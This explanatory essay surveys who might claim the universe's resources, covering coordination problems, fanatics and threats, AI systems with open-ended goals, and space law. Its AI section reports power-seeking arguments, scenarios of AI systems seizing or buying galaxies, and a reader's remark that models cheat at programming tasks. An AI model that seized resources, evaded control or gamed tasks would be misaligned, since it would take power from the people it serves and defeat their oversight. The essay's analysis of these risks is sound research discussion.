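A person acting alone switches to copies after spending $400 on comforts, because another dollar of comfort is then worth less than a dollar of copies. When everyone acts together, each dollar a person contributes comes with ten billion dollars for the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to the contributor, twice as much as a dollar of copies, so people buy no copies and switch from comforts to the shared good after only $100.

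In this model, an owner who cares very slightly about the shared good makes the same choice as one who cares a great deal. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as a shared good, and possibly a few billion times, so it favours spreading power widely, as long as the people with power can coordinate.

### Who would pay?

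Each of the million owners has a reason to cheat. If everyone else contributes, an owner who secretly keeps their galaxy gains a galaxy of copies, worth 1, and loses only a thousandth from the shared good. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes.

One proposed solution to the problem is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires every signature, but if it requires fewer, people may decline to sign in the hope that it succeeds without them. Forethought modelled a contract that needs 90% of a population to sign. With 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on copies, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Larger populations help only when the gains are enormous. Among 100 million people,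 the contract succeeds 99% of the time if they value the shared good 0.1% as much as copies. If they value it 0.001% as much, success is almost impossible, even though everyone would gain about $900 for each dollar paid.

Offering signers a small payment if the contract fails does little to persuade people to sign, since they hold back in the hope that it will succeed without them. Superintelligent AI might make contracts easier to enforce, but it would also give people a new way to avoid signing. Those who expected to be asked for a contribution could alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good. If the organisers then left them out of the deal, they could keep their galaxies while others contributed. Organisers could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might rush to alter themselves before the organisers made that promise.

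Taxes avoid these problems, because a government can make everyone pay. Each of the million owners would vote for a law that took every galaxy for the shared good, although none would give up their own galaxy unless the others did too. Forethought considers this the best method so far, but it has drawbacks. A majority can tax people for things they do not value and ignore what minorities care about. A universe divided among millions of independent settlements would also have no government able to collect the tax.

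A stranger possibility needs no government. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of minds that reason much as we do but are too far away to contact. Someone deciding whether to fund the shared good might treat their own choice as evidence of what all those minds will choose. Keeping a galaxy for copies would then suggest that the others will do the same, so nobody could expect to free-ride. Forethought calls this "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and it could persuade even a selfish ruler with no one to bargain with. It works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice, which says they should consider what their actions indicate as well as what they cause. MacAskill finds the idea exciting but does not want to rely on such controversial premises.

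### When pooling changes little

The results above assume that people value both copies and the shared good linearly. Suppose instead that both have diminishing returns, and that each person's value is

√x + 0.1√g,

where x is what they spend on themselves and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give the following results for 10,000 people with equal shares. If they act separately, they spend only a millionth of their resources on the shared good. A single ruler with the same preferences would spend about 1%, because one person's private wants fade faster than those of 10,000 people. If the 10,000 act together, they spend 99%. Spreading ownership widely without any means of coordination is therefore the worst of the three for the shared good.

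A ruler can do better than even a coordinated population if private wants have a fixed limit and people insist on satisfying them first, since a ruler has only one set of wants to satisfy. With a very large surplus, though, the difference is tiny, because everyone's wants together take up very little of it.

Pooling makes no difference if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes regardless of what those causes achieve, as many seem to do now. One explanation is that a person's selfish and moral sides bargain with each other as if they were two people. If both sides have the same kind of diminishing returns, each side's fraction stays constant as the person gets richer. If the moral side's utility is linear in resources and the selfish side's is logarithmic, the moral fraction grows with wealth.

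Pooling also requires people to share a goal, which may not be a good one. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave most of space as a nature reserve. People may also prefer to pool with a smaller group that shares more of their values. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation one hundredth as much as a dollar spent on copies, and a dollar spent on a good that all humanity shares one ten-thousandth as much. With a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion, each dollar contributed to the national pool is worth ten million dollars of copies to this person, while a dollar contributed to the worldwide pool is worth one million. The nationalists would fund their nation, even though they all place some value on the wider good.

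## What would cruel or fanatical claimants do?

When a collector outbids an altruist for a galaxy, the altruist loses whatever good they would have done with it. If the buyer wants other beings to suffer there, the altruist would rather the galaxy had stayed empty. How much space such buyers would want depends on their motives. Some people do not care about others, some enjoy hurting them, and some follow a doctrine that requires it.

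### People who do not care about others

The online essay *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. Psychologists measure it through "dark" traits such as psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse), narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation). A meta-analysis, *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), found that these traits tend to occur together and are somewhat more common among men. Available data suggest that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of people, or at least 160 million, though the two groups overlap. Both figures depend on a fairly arbitrary cut-off, since everyone has these traits to some degree.

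A person with such traits need not want galaxies. Someone with no concern for others may want only comfort, and would then sell distant stars as readily as anyone else, without minding what the buyer planned to do there. People who crave admiration or control often want it from particular people, such as a spouse, a rival or a nation. They can do terrible harm while using almost none of the surplus. Their want becomes open-ended only if they start creating new people to rule, and even then a single star goes a long way. At 100 watts per person, the Sun's output could sustain

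(4 × 10²⁶) ÷ 100 = 4 × 10²⁴ people,

or 500 trillion times the present population.

### People who enjoy cruelty

SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, points out that some people are violent purely for enjoyment, sometimes even when they lose something by it. Questionnaires on "everyday sadism", ordinary people's enjoyment of cruelty, rank respondents from low to high with no natural line between sadists and everyone else. They therefore give no prevalence figure to compare with the 2% for psychopathy.

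The enjoyment of cruelty probably has limits. A sadist who wants to watch someone suffer gains nothing from a victim in a galaxy they will never see, and may tire of cruelty as other people tire of luxuries. Convincing imitations that feel nothing might satisfy them just as well. But someone who values suffering itself, wherever it happens, could have a linear want. Nobody has measured how common such a want is, but suppose, as an illustration, that one person in a million has it, which would be 8,000 people. If one person in ten has linear wants, and those people divide the accessible universe equally, the 8,000 would together get 200,000 galaxies.

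### People with a doctrine

Fanatics may think cruelty is right even if they take no pleasure in it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of the world, fit this description. The estimate includes religious fundamentalists, extreme ethno-nationalists and revolutionary communists, and is based mainly on surveys of support for ideological violence. They call it highly uncertain because people may endorse violence they would never commit or hide their real views.

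If everyone received an equal share of the accessible universe, that many people would together start with between 1.25 and 2.5 billion galaxies. But many of the survey questions were about laws, nations and religions on Earth. Someone who wants a religious state in one country does not need a galaxy. The want is unbounded only if the doctrine applies everywhere, as it does for a believer who thinks each new world of worshippers is as good as the last. Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to be more likely than others to want everything arranged according to their ideology. They mention Hitler's thousand-year Reich and others' hopes for a global caliphate or a world revolution, which were enormous ambitions but limited to Earth.

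Fanatics may also make demands about galaxies they do not own. Someone who thinks happy digital minds are an abomination wants a veto over what everyone else builds, and no amount of territory would satisfy them. If they regard any compromise as betrayal, they would not readily sell the veto either.

Altruists can become fanatics too. One reader of the essay warned that a dogmatic person who believes the distant future holds almost infinite value could decide that this justifies any means today. Althaus shares this concern.

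### How much a hell would cost

In a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, Althaus and colleagues also asked about punishment. They analysed the 1,084 people who met their inclusion criteria. One question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to make all evil people suffer extremely forever. They counted only those who agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. All three answers were given by 11 to 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and by 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

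The online samples did not represent whole countries, and paid respondents may have answered abstract questions without much thought. Support for creating hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with sadism, and of 0.26 to 0.37 with various signs of fanaticism, so most of the variation in support comes from something other than sadism.

Punishing particular people takes very few resources. One percent of humanity is 80 million people, and at 100 watts each they would need 8 billion watts, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Anyone who owned a star could supply that much power, so outbidding such a person for the rest of the universe would not prevent the punishment. The number of victims could also grow. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and counting more people as enemies.

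### From scarcity to abundance

Trait surveys record answers from people living in a world where cruelty usually has bad consequences for the perpetrator and is often illegal. They cannot show what the same people would do with a galaxy, or whether they would still want to hurt anyone after a thousand years of comfort. Althaus and colleagues say that fanatical movements attract people who lack meaning, security or status, and they think technological progress could remove much of the despair and resentment behind these movements.

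Abundance might also make things worse. Another reader suggested that people who no longer need to cooperate to get rich may turn to status contests and political hatred, noting that the most ideological Americans tend to be well off. Althaus thought material insecurity might explain more of America's bitter politics, but agreed that status contests could become more common. He also expected disagreements about basic values to matter more once nobody needed a job.

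By the essay's count, fanatics caused 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. One critic called this circular, because the list includes only intentional killing. Althaus replied that people also kill intentionally for other reasons, such as greed in King Leopold's Congo. Indonesia is a harder case. Western powers encouraged the killing of 500,000 to a million people there in 1965 and 1966, and Althaus attributes this largely to fanatical anti-communism. But if supporters of liberal democracy count as fanatics whenever they back a massacre, the label is of little use for predicting who will commit the next one.

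The character of leaders may matter more than how common these traits are. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Suppose 2% of people have such traits and are ten times as likely as others to gain power. They would then make up

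(0.02 × 10) ÷ (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) = 17%

of the powerful. The factor of ten is invented, but a much smaller one would still make the general population a poor guide to its rulers.

Fanatics also put themselves at a disadvantage by rejecting useful evidence and quarreling with potential allies. Althaus and colleagues name only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output. Doctrines can also soften under pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after years of pressure from the American government, and whose members now mostly disapprove of the practice. But Althaus and colleagues fear that advanced AI could let a ruler live indefinitely and crush all opposition, in which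 case a doctrine might never have to change.

### Do more people want good than bad?

One reason for hope is that many people want good outcomes for their own sake, and few want bad ones. Even if both groups have linear wants, far more of the surplus should then go to good uses. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the bad uses are. If g is the share of galaxies that go to good uses, b the share that go to bad ones, and w the number of good galaxies it takes to make up for one bad one, the total value is

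g − wb.

In the market with a hundred eager buyers, the ten altruists directed about 10% of the distant resources. If people who value suffering directed 0.1%, the good would outweigh the bad as long as w was below 100. If they directed 1%, w would have to be below 10. Forethought gives two reasons why w might be high. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good that could compensate for them.

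People also cause a great deal of harm without wanting to. Farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, and few of the people who buy the meat want animals to suffer. A third reader thought people who preserve wilderness for its beauty might do more harm than fanatics, because wild animals suffer on such a large scale. Althaus replied that these people value the ecosystem, not the suffering, so they might let someone remove the suffering if the rest stayed intact. That makes incidental harm easier to end through bargaining, if someone cares enough to pay for it.

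### Threats

Even someone who gets nothing out of suffering may find it useful to threaten to cause it. In Forethought's example of a value-destroying threat, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

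Suppose Bob owns 100 galaxies, each worth 1 to him. Alice owns one, and threatens to create suffering there that Bob considers as bad as losing 50 of his. If he refuses her demands and she carries out the threat, he is left with a value of 50. If he gives her 49 galaxies instead, he is left with 51, which is better for him. If Alice had merely outbid him for one more galaxy, he would have missed out on a gain of 1.

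In an ordinary market, people who value galaxies more end up with more of them. Under threat, those who care most about preventing harm lose the most, because someone indifferent to animals would give up nothing to stop a threat to harm them. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop providing it. According to a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, such threats are less worrying because she can generally put more pressure on him with the same resources by threatening to cause a specific harm.

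Alice gains nothing by carrying out her threat once Bob has refused. But Bob will give in only if he expects her to carry it out, so she has a reason to bind herself in advance. The unbreakable contracts that would stop people from cheating in moral trades could also make threats like hers believable. If Bob has also bound himself never to give in, the animals suffer and neither side gains. A known policy of refusal might deter people who make threats for profit, but not those who want the suffering anyway.

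Fanatics may be especially effective at making threats. Althaus and colleagues argue that people readily believe a fanatic who threatens violence but doubt one who promises peace to those he considers evil. This makes fanatics dangerous to oppose and hard to trade with.

Little public research exists on such threats, partly because writers fear that spreading the idea could encourage people to make them. Forethought says it has not studied the problem in depth.

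### How much a few carried-out threats would matter

How much value threats would destroy depends on how good and bad things add up. Suppose people carry out threats in 1% of the 20 billion accessible galaxies, or 200 million, and use all the others well. If value has no upper limit and a bad galaxy cancels one good one, the total is worth

19.8 billion − 0.2 billion = 19.6 billion

good galaxies. If a bad galaxy cancels a hundred good ones, the total is −0.2 billion, which is worse than an empty universe.

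Some moral views instead put a ceiling on how good the world can be. Say the ceiling is the value of a million good galaxies. If bad things count as much as good ones and are subtracted before the ceiling applies, the remaining 19.6 billion is far above it, so the threats don't lower the world's value. If good and bad count separately, the good galaxies contribute only one million. The total would then be zero if the bad ones had a matching limit of minus one million, or −199 million if they had no limit.

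Forethought examines these types of view to determine when trade could produce a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of its potential value.

| How the moral view counts value | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carried-out threats | If nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling; bad subtracted from good first; bad not much weightier | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
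| Ceiling; bad subtracted from good first; bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling; good and bad counted separately | Unlikely; total value zero at best | Likely |
| No ceiling; bad not much weightier | Uncertain | Unlikely unless other views can share the same resources |
| No ceiling; bad much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views can share the same resources |

The outlook without a ceiling is worse than the 19.6 billion in the example suggests, because rival claimants with linear wants would use many of the other galaxies for their own purposes. Preventing threats would not solve that problem, but it would make a large difference to most of the other views. Since nobody can be confident which view is right, Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot.

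### Bans and decoys

One remedy is to ban the worst acts. Althaus and colleagues suggest a founding charter for civilization after advanced AI, whose most important rule might forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Most people would probably accept this, but those who think evil people deserve endless torment might see it as a ban on justice. Everyone would also have to agree on which beings are sentient, and someone would have to watch distant settlements.

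If each group governs its own territory in space, fanatics can do as they like in theirs. Having everyone vote on common rules instead gives fanatics a say in the rules for everyone else. A ban on causing suffering would not stop people from threatening other things, such as a forest or a holy place.

A law against threats would cover more, but courts would face the same problem as buyers in a moral trade, who cannot tell an honest plan from one invented to get a payment. Those who expect to profit from threats also have no reason to accept such a law unless others compensate them, which would reward them for being dangerous. Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent threats and also be stable and acceptable to all sides. Agreement might be easier early on, before anyone knows who will make threats and who will receive them.

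Forethought also cites Tobias Baumann's 2018 proposal for surrogate goals, which would make threats less harmful when people carry them out. Bob would adopt an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a certain useless metal ball, and take it as seriously as animal suffering. Alice could then make the same demand by threatening to produce the ball, and if Bob refused, no animal would suffer. She would have to believe that he cared about the ball, and he could still lose 49 galaxies to her. The surrogate goal would not work on a sadist or a fanatic who wanted the suffering itself.

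## Would AI systems with open-ended goals become the main claimants?

The claimants considered so far have mostly been people, and few people may have any use for a million galaxies. Some AI systems, however, might have open-ended goals, which more resources would always advance, and anyone who could build one such system could run many copies of it. These systems might take the surplus by force, buy it under laws that let them own property, or manage it for human owners. The outcome depends on the systems' goals and how much risk they will accept to achieve them.

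### Why almost any goal might call for resources

An AI system could seek galaxies even if nobody designed it to. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would find the same few things useful, such as staying in existence, improving their own abilities and acquiring resources. Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in *Superintelligence* and combined it with the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. For example, a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could use more matter to build more computers and calculate more digits.

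Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to earn it because the effort and the risk of failure are too great. An AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources.

To test the general claim, Gallow imagines choosing an agent's desires at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions, even if one would bring it more resources. Gallow does find weaker tendencies towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping present desires, and towards actions that give the agent more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a free choice among nine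 others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it picks the second door 90% of the time. But more choices later are not the same as more resources, and Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about. If one position offers every prospect that another does, plus some more, no rational agent will do worse by choosing it, whatever its goal. Resources that help with any purpose would give an agent power in this sense. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that likes nearly every outcome mainly wants protection against a few disasters, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about its few favourites. Tarsney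 proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when almost absolute power is within reach, since an agent that could bring about nearly anything could bring about whatever it wanted most.

Other philosophers also think the argument needs more premises. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the mathematical results often cited to support it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent may never learn to do what would serve its goal, so the argument needs assumptions about how the agent learns and how people train it.

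These criticisms give reason to doubt that most AI systems would seek resources. They matter less for the surplus, which a few systems could claim if everyone else had little use for it. But even a system with an open-ended goal must decide whether gathering resources is worth the delay. Suppose it produces one unit of whatever it values each year, and could stop for d years to build equipment that doubles its output. Over the next T years it produces T units if it carries on, and

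2(T − d)

if it stops to build. Building is better whenever T is more than 2d, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile for any system that cares about more than the next 20 years.

Distant galaxies take far longer to reach. A system with a pure time preference of 0.1% a year would give almost no weight to using a galaxy a million years from now, though it might still seek the solar system's resources. The AI systems most likely to claim the rest of the universe are therefore patient ones with open-ended goals.

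### A sure payment or a chance at everything

Developers might be able to build systems whose wants run out or fade quickly. The difference shows up most clearly when a system must choose between a certain payment and a gamble on everything. Suppose it has a 50% chance of gaining control of all 20 billion accessible galaxies, and will be left with nothing if it fails. (The logarithmic system in the table keeps one star if it fails, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

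| What the system wants | Value of holding x | Certain holding that is worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with no fading | x | 10 billion galaxies |
| Always more, but with logarithmic fading | log x | 45 billion stars, or less than half a Milky Way |
| One star and nothing beyond it | x, up to one star | Half a star |
| Always more, but with a ceiling on total value | 1 − e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars | $69 |

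Only the system in the first row must receive a large part of the universe to give up the gamble. The system in the third row is satiable. The system in the last row is bounded but not satiable, because each extra dollar adds some value while the total stays below 1.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to approximate the bounded formula. Under that formula, a system's willingness to gamble a given sum does not change as it gets richer. Forethought also allows for distrust. Suppose the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A payment of x dollars then beats a 50% chance of everything if

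0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which takes about $394. At an annual discount rate of 10%, that is worth about 10 cents a day. A linear system with the same doubts would demand 98% of the universe.

The degree of risk aversion does not have to be exact. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which a very capable worker could easily earn. But an extremely risk-averse system might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain wage.

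Payment won't deter a system that is almost sure it could take control. If it expects a 99% chance of success and a 51% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough, because no payment could be worth more to it than controlling everything. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with earlier and weaker systems, which could reveal that they have unintended goals or help make later systems safe. These systems would need reason to believe the offers, since developers control most of the information they receive and other people may make false offers. Forethought suggests building trust through a long record of payments, backed by charitable trusts or legal rights.

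*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended wants when these take few resources to meet. The system might then concentrate on being helpful. The essay treats this as a fallback in case developers fail to prevent such wants.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls AI designs "modest" if they give a system little to gain from taking over the world, either because its satisfaction has a low ceiling or because it heavily discounts the future. A modest system would not fight for galaxies or outbid a collector for them. But a system with a low ceiling would still accept a galaxy it could have without giving anything up. If truly satiated people gave their galaxies away, even a system with very little use for them might end up with a large share.

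### How present models answer

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, should switch to the sure amount at about ten tokens. OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that point. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, and the later GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which in this test counts as fully risk-neutral.

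Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly answer by calculating the average, which would also explain why rewording the question changes their answers less. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and paid more attention to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, all four of the most advanced models in that test became more cautious. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at about 8% less than its average, and Claude Opus 5 at about 15% less. When the researchers told models that the tokens would determine something further, such as how much computing power a system received, eight of the nine models changed their answers, nearly always becoming more cautious.

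Training can also change these attitudes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used written descriptions of a risk-averse character that followed the bounded formula, and trained four publicly available models to behave as if the description were always in front of them. The trained models chose long-shot bets less often, even though they had not practised on questions in the test's format. When the format changed, the best versions of two models made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for versions trained on worked examples. For the other two models, training on worked examples did at least as well.

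As side effects, one of the four models became too cautious and turned down bets it should have taken, and all four showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. That preference could be a drawback in an assistant, but it would also make an AI less inclined to claim resources in distant space.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model has an open-ended goal. A model that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 may dislike risk, or it may have little use for the extra $60, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations. A model that calculates averages in a quiz about tokens may simply be doing arithmetic. Answers about imaginary money also don't show what the same model would do as an agent controlling real resources. However, the studies show that attitudes to risk differ between advanced models and change with training, so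 developers have some influence over these attitudes.

### Taking the surplus

An AI system that could seize the galaxies with almost no risk would have little reason to trade for them. Tarsney thinks the argument about power is most predictive in this case. It is much less predictive where many agents keep one another in check, because they have more to lose by seeking power.

An AI system that took control of the galaxies would not necessarily harm the people who wanted little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a system might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power and still place some value on foreigners' lives. Forethought describes a system that cares about people to some degree and takes over without violence. It controls the resources outside the solar system and leaves humans a flourishing, self-governing society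 on Earth.

If an AI system with open-ended goals took the surplus, people with modest wants would lose almost nothing they could use, but anyone who had hoped to fill galaxies with happy lives would lose nearly everything unless the system shared that aim. It might instead produce something worthless, something horrific, or a civilization of AI systems that flourished in its own way. Forethought therefore thinks developers should try to give AI systems good values even if they also have ways to control them, because the values would still matter if control failed.

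### Buying it

AI systems might also acquire galaxies lawfully. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They aim to protect people. They expect some AI systems to have goals that conflict with human goals, which would give each side a reason to attack first.

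In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, although both sides would prefer peace to mutual attack. A contract not to attack would not help, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gotten by attacking.

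The result depends on patience. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before it, an endless series of them is worth only

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,

and attacking is again the better choice. It also depends on the size of the prize. A system that could win the accessible universe by force would compare its gains from trade with that, not with 5,000.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at everything. They imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Time it spends maintaining its own computers is time it can't spend finding primes, so it might pay people to do the maintenance. Critics reply that machines, unlike human workers, can be produced whenever there is work for them, so another machine might soon do the maintenance for less than a person needs to live on.

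Galaxies would be worth buying even if human work were not. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources protects people only until the resources have changed hands. If people sold their galaxies all at once and had nothing else to offer, the buyers would gain nothing more by keeping the peace. Payment in instalments would not solve this, because the buyers could attack to avoid the remaining payments. Sellers would be safer if they released their claims gradually, or if some other power could enforce the contract.

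If the law did hold, AI buyers would be very good for people who want little. Suppose AI systems join the thousand-person market, with its ten eager buyers and 990 sellers. They have built up 1,000 units of near resources of their own, as much as all the people have together, and they spend 90% of their wealth on distant ones. The price p of a distant unit settles where

9.99(1 + p) + 900 = 1,000p

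p = 909.99 ÷ 990.01 ≈ 0.92.

The AI systems buy about 98% of the distant resources, and the ten eager people end up with less than 2% instead of 90%. Each of the 990 sellers has about 1.92 near units instead of 1.01. The altruists and collectors who would have bought cheaply from their neighbours lose out.

How bad this is for the altruists depends on who the buyers are. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds, which run on computers, might gain far more from a given amount of resources than humans do. Suppose one of them ran on 10 watts, a tenth of what a human body uses, and experienced a thousand years in each calendar year. The same energy would give it 10,000 times as many years of experience as it would give a human. If those years were as happy as human ones, an altruist who wanted as much happiness as possible would fill a galaxy with such minds anyway, and might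 be content to see them buy it.

A market would not reliably direct resources to those who would benefit most, though, because it responds to what buyers can pay. A digital mind with an enormous capacity for happiness but no money would get nothing, while a system that felt nothing could buy galaxies to search for prime numbers. Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not distinguish between the two, since it depends only on whether a system responds to incentives. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital and thinks nobody yet knows which economic and political rights they should have, especially since they could multiply so quickly. It suggests that any early laws on these rights should expire unless lawmakers renew them.

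### Holding it for human owners

AI systems might instead manage the galaxies for people who still owned them. Much of the discussion of savers and investors assumes this by treating machines as property that people can own and leave to their heirs. A critic writing in January 2026 rejected that assumption and the idea that shares in AI companies might one day buy galaxies. The critic argued that property rights are entries in government records that last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. If there were many superintelligent systems, they might respect one another's property to avoid destructive wars, but they would have no need to respect humans' property. Even a system that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it came to power.

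One reader agreed that people would keep nothing if AI systems pursued goals of their own, but thought property could survive if the systems did as their developers intended. Developers already train models to follow a written specification, which includes instructions such as serving users well. The reader expected later versions to still require models to obey the law and defer to some kind of company board. Anyone trying to rewrite the specification for personal gain would have to get the change past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If the same method worked for superintelligent systems, existing governments would ask them for advice, and money and property would carry over, partly because nobody would have had time to replace them.

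The critic answered that the specifications were written for chatbots and barely cover how a system should behave once it could take over. Another reader added that models still cheat at programming tasks, a sign that they have not fully absorbed the rules. Others doubted that a company's leaders would face much resistance if they wanted the systems to serve them alone. In that case, only a small group of people would keep their claims.

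So under the reply, property survives only if developers can make a system follow its instructions even when it is powerful enough to ignore them, which they have not yet managed to do. The critic's examples show that a legal title alone offers no protection, but they leave open whether developers can solve this problem.

Even obedient AI systems could accumulate much of the surplus for owners who want little, if those owners tell them to keep investing and never revisit the instruction.

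## Which values do different rules of ownership favour?

An AI system can hold a galaxy for a contented owner only if some rule makes her the owner. Nobody owns a star today, and no government has a procedure for granting one. Some possible rules would favour people who act quickly, others would favour the wealthy or large groups, and a few would leave most of the surplus with people who have little use for it.

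### What the law allows in 2026

More than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space. Under Article II, outer space and the bodies in it are "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty sets no outer boundary, so it covers a star in Andromeda as well as the Moon. A country that launches a probe keeps jurisdiction over it but gains no title to its landing site. Any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

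Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, and lawyers disagree about what this means for private owners. Many argue that a private title is worthless unless a government recognizes it, and that a government would be appropriating territory by doing so. Salter (2026) disagrees in *How do we settle the final frontier?*. Article VI requires governments to authorize and supervise private activity in space, but Salter thinks supervision doesn't amount to jurisdiction, so a privately owned settlement might be easier to reconcile with the treaty than a government one.

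Salter's model is a draft lease that Spencer Heath MacCallum published in 1996 for an imaginary orbital community. A company would own the whole community, lease sites to residents in perpetuity and promise never to tax them. Residents who disliked the terms could leave, but leaving gets harder with distance. A permanent ban on taxes would also remove the simplest way to pay for a moral public good.

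The treaty does not settle who owns material that someone digs up and takes away, and several countries have settled this for their own companies. In 2015 the US Congress entitled Americans to possess, own, use and sell any resources they recover in space, and added that the United States was not claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law establishes that people can own space resources. In 2019 the United Arab Emirates provided for permits to extract and trade them. Japan's 2021 law gives a company ownership of what it mines under an approved plan.

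These laws suit a company that wants to mine ice and would remove only a tiny part of the Moon. But they set no limit on how much of a body one company may take. An advanced civilization might dismantle an entire planet, or surround a star with collectors and use all its light. If a company may own everything it removes from a planet but not the planet itself, it is unclear what the ban on owning the planet means once the company has removed all of it.

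The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the Outer Space Treaty. It declares the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and bars any state, organization or person from owning resources still in the ground. Its members also promise to set up an international body to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. But only 17 countries remained in the agreement after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The agreement also applies only within the solar system.

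The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, have attracted far more support. More than 60 countries have now signed, though not China or Russia. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also plan to announce temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. A safety zone is not property, but a country that reaches a good site first could use one to make the site harder for others to use. The Accords name the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids as places where signatories may operate, but not other stars.

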